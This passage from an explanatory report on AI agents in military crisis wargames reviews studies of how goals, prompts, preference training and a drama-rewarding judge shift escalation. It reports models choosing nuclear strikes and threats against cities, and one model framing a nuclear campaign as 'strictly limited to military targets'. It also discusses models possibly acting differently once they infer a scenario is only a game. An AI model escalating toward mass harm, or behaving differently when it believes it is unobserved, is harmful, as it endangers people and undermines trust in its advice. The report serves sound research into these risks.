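The evidence that goals and instructions affect behavior is stronger, because researchers have changed them while keeping the model the same. Jaipersaud and Creager scored how important the model considered each goal and how severe it considered each harm. Adding the two influences explained more than half of the variation in the model's choices across conflicts they had held back for testing.

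In this approach, the chance of choosing harm is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the model's margin in favor of harm. A more important goal raises d, and a more severe harm lowers it. Suppose d is −2 for a minor goal, which gives a 12% chance of harm. If a vital goal raises d by 1.5, the chance becomes 38%. Many crisis simulations give the agent a vital goal, such as the survival of a nation.

Even goals that sound cautious can make models more aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without three priorities from the president, which were, in order, to protect American troops, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalating the crisis. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and the other two models became less likely to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon. The models may have given the most weight to protecting the troops, which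 was listed first.

Instructions can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter asked the agents to write private thoughts about de-escalation before they acted. The instruction took fewer than 50 extra words in a prompt of about 1,800. It cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Asking the agents to balance their objectives against the risk of a bad reaction cut the score by 28%.

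Dramatic wording had a smaller effect in the benchmark. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change significantly for the other five models. The added sentences combined a threat with a suggestion, so the results don't show which of the two mattered.

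### Knowing that it is a game

A model might launch missiles in a simulation because it has inferred that nobody will die. Rivera and colleagues told every agent that the consequences were real, but they named the countries after colors, so a model could easily have inferred that the crisis was fictional. If it did, its choices would be more like moves in a board game than the advice it would give a government.

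The comparison with the experts helps a little here. The experts also knew they were playing a game, so that knowledge alone can't explain why the models sometimes behaved differently from them. Lamparth and colleagues also told the models more emphatically that the players were only acting as military leaders, and the main differences remained.

The explanation could still hold for nuclear games, where a person may feel some horror at a simulated strike and a model may not. A direct test would give the same crisis to two copies of a model, tell one that it was a game, and give the other convincing evidence that it was real, since just saying so might not be enough.

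### Preference training

The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base is the best sign that later training restrains escalation. In the games that began peacefully, GPT-4 launched no nuclear attacks, while they made up 7% of the base model's actions. But the base model had not been trained to follow instructions, and it received a shorter history of the game because it could read less text at once, so some of its strikes may have come from confusion about the task rather than a tendency to escalate.

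Payne thinks GPT-5.2 may have shown restraint in games without deadlines because RLHF made it very reluctant to escalate, and that enough pressure can overcome this reluctance. When GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign near the end of one game, it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne acknowledges that outsiders can't confirm the RLHF explanation without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

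Models reacted differently to the same story in these games. In the crisis about wavering allies, Claude and Gemini reached the level of threatening cities in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. The text described backing down as weakness in both games, so a dramatic script alone was not enough to produce a nuclear war. The difference could come from preference training, from the rest of the models' training, or from how two particular opponents provoke each other.

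### How much a reward for drama could add

Suppose a judge that rewards interesting behavior made nuclear options twice as likely relative to the others. By the selection formula, one round of selection would raise their share from 8% to about 15% for the most restrained model in the benchmark, and from 23% to about 37% for the least restrained. Most of the increase would be in threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, so the judge would have had no examples of it to reward.

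A judge might not favor nuclear options. Claude's game against itself ended in 7 turns, while GPT-5.2's lasted all 40. A judge who scored each turn for excitement might prefer Claude's game, but one who rewarded keeping the story going could favor the leaders who never fired a nuclear weapon.
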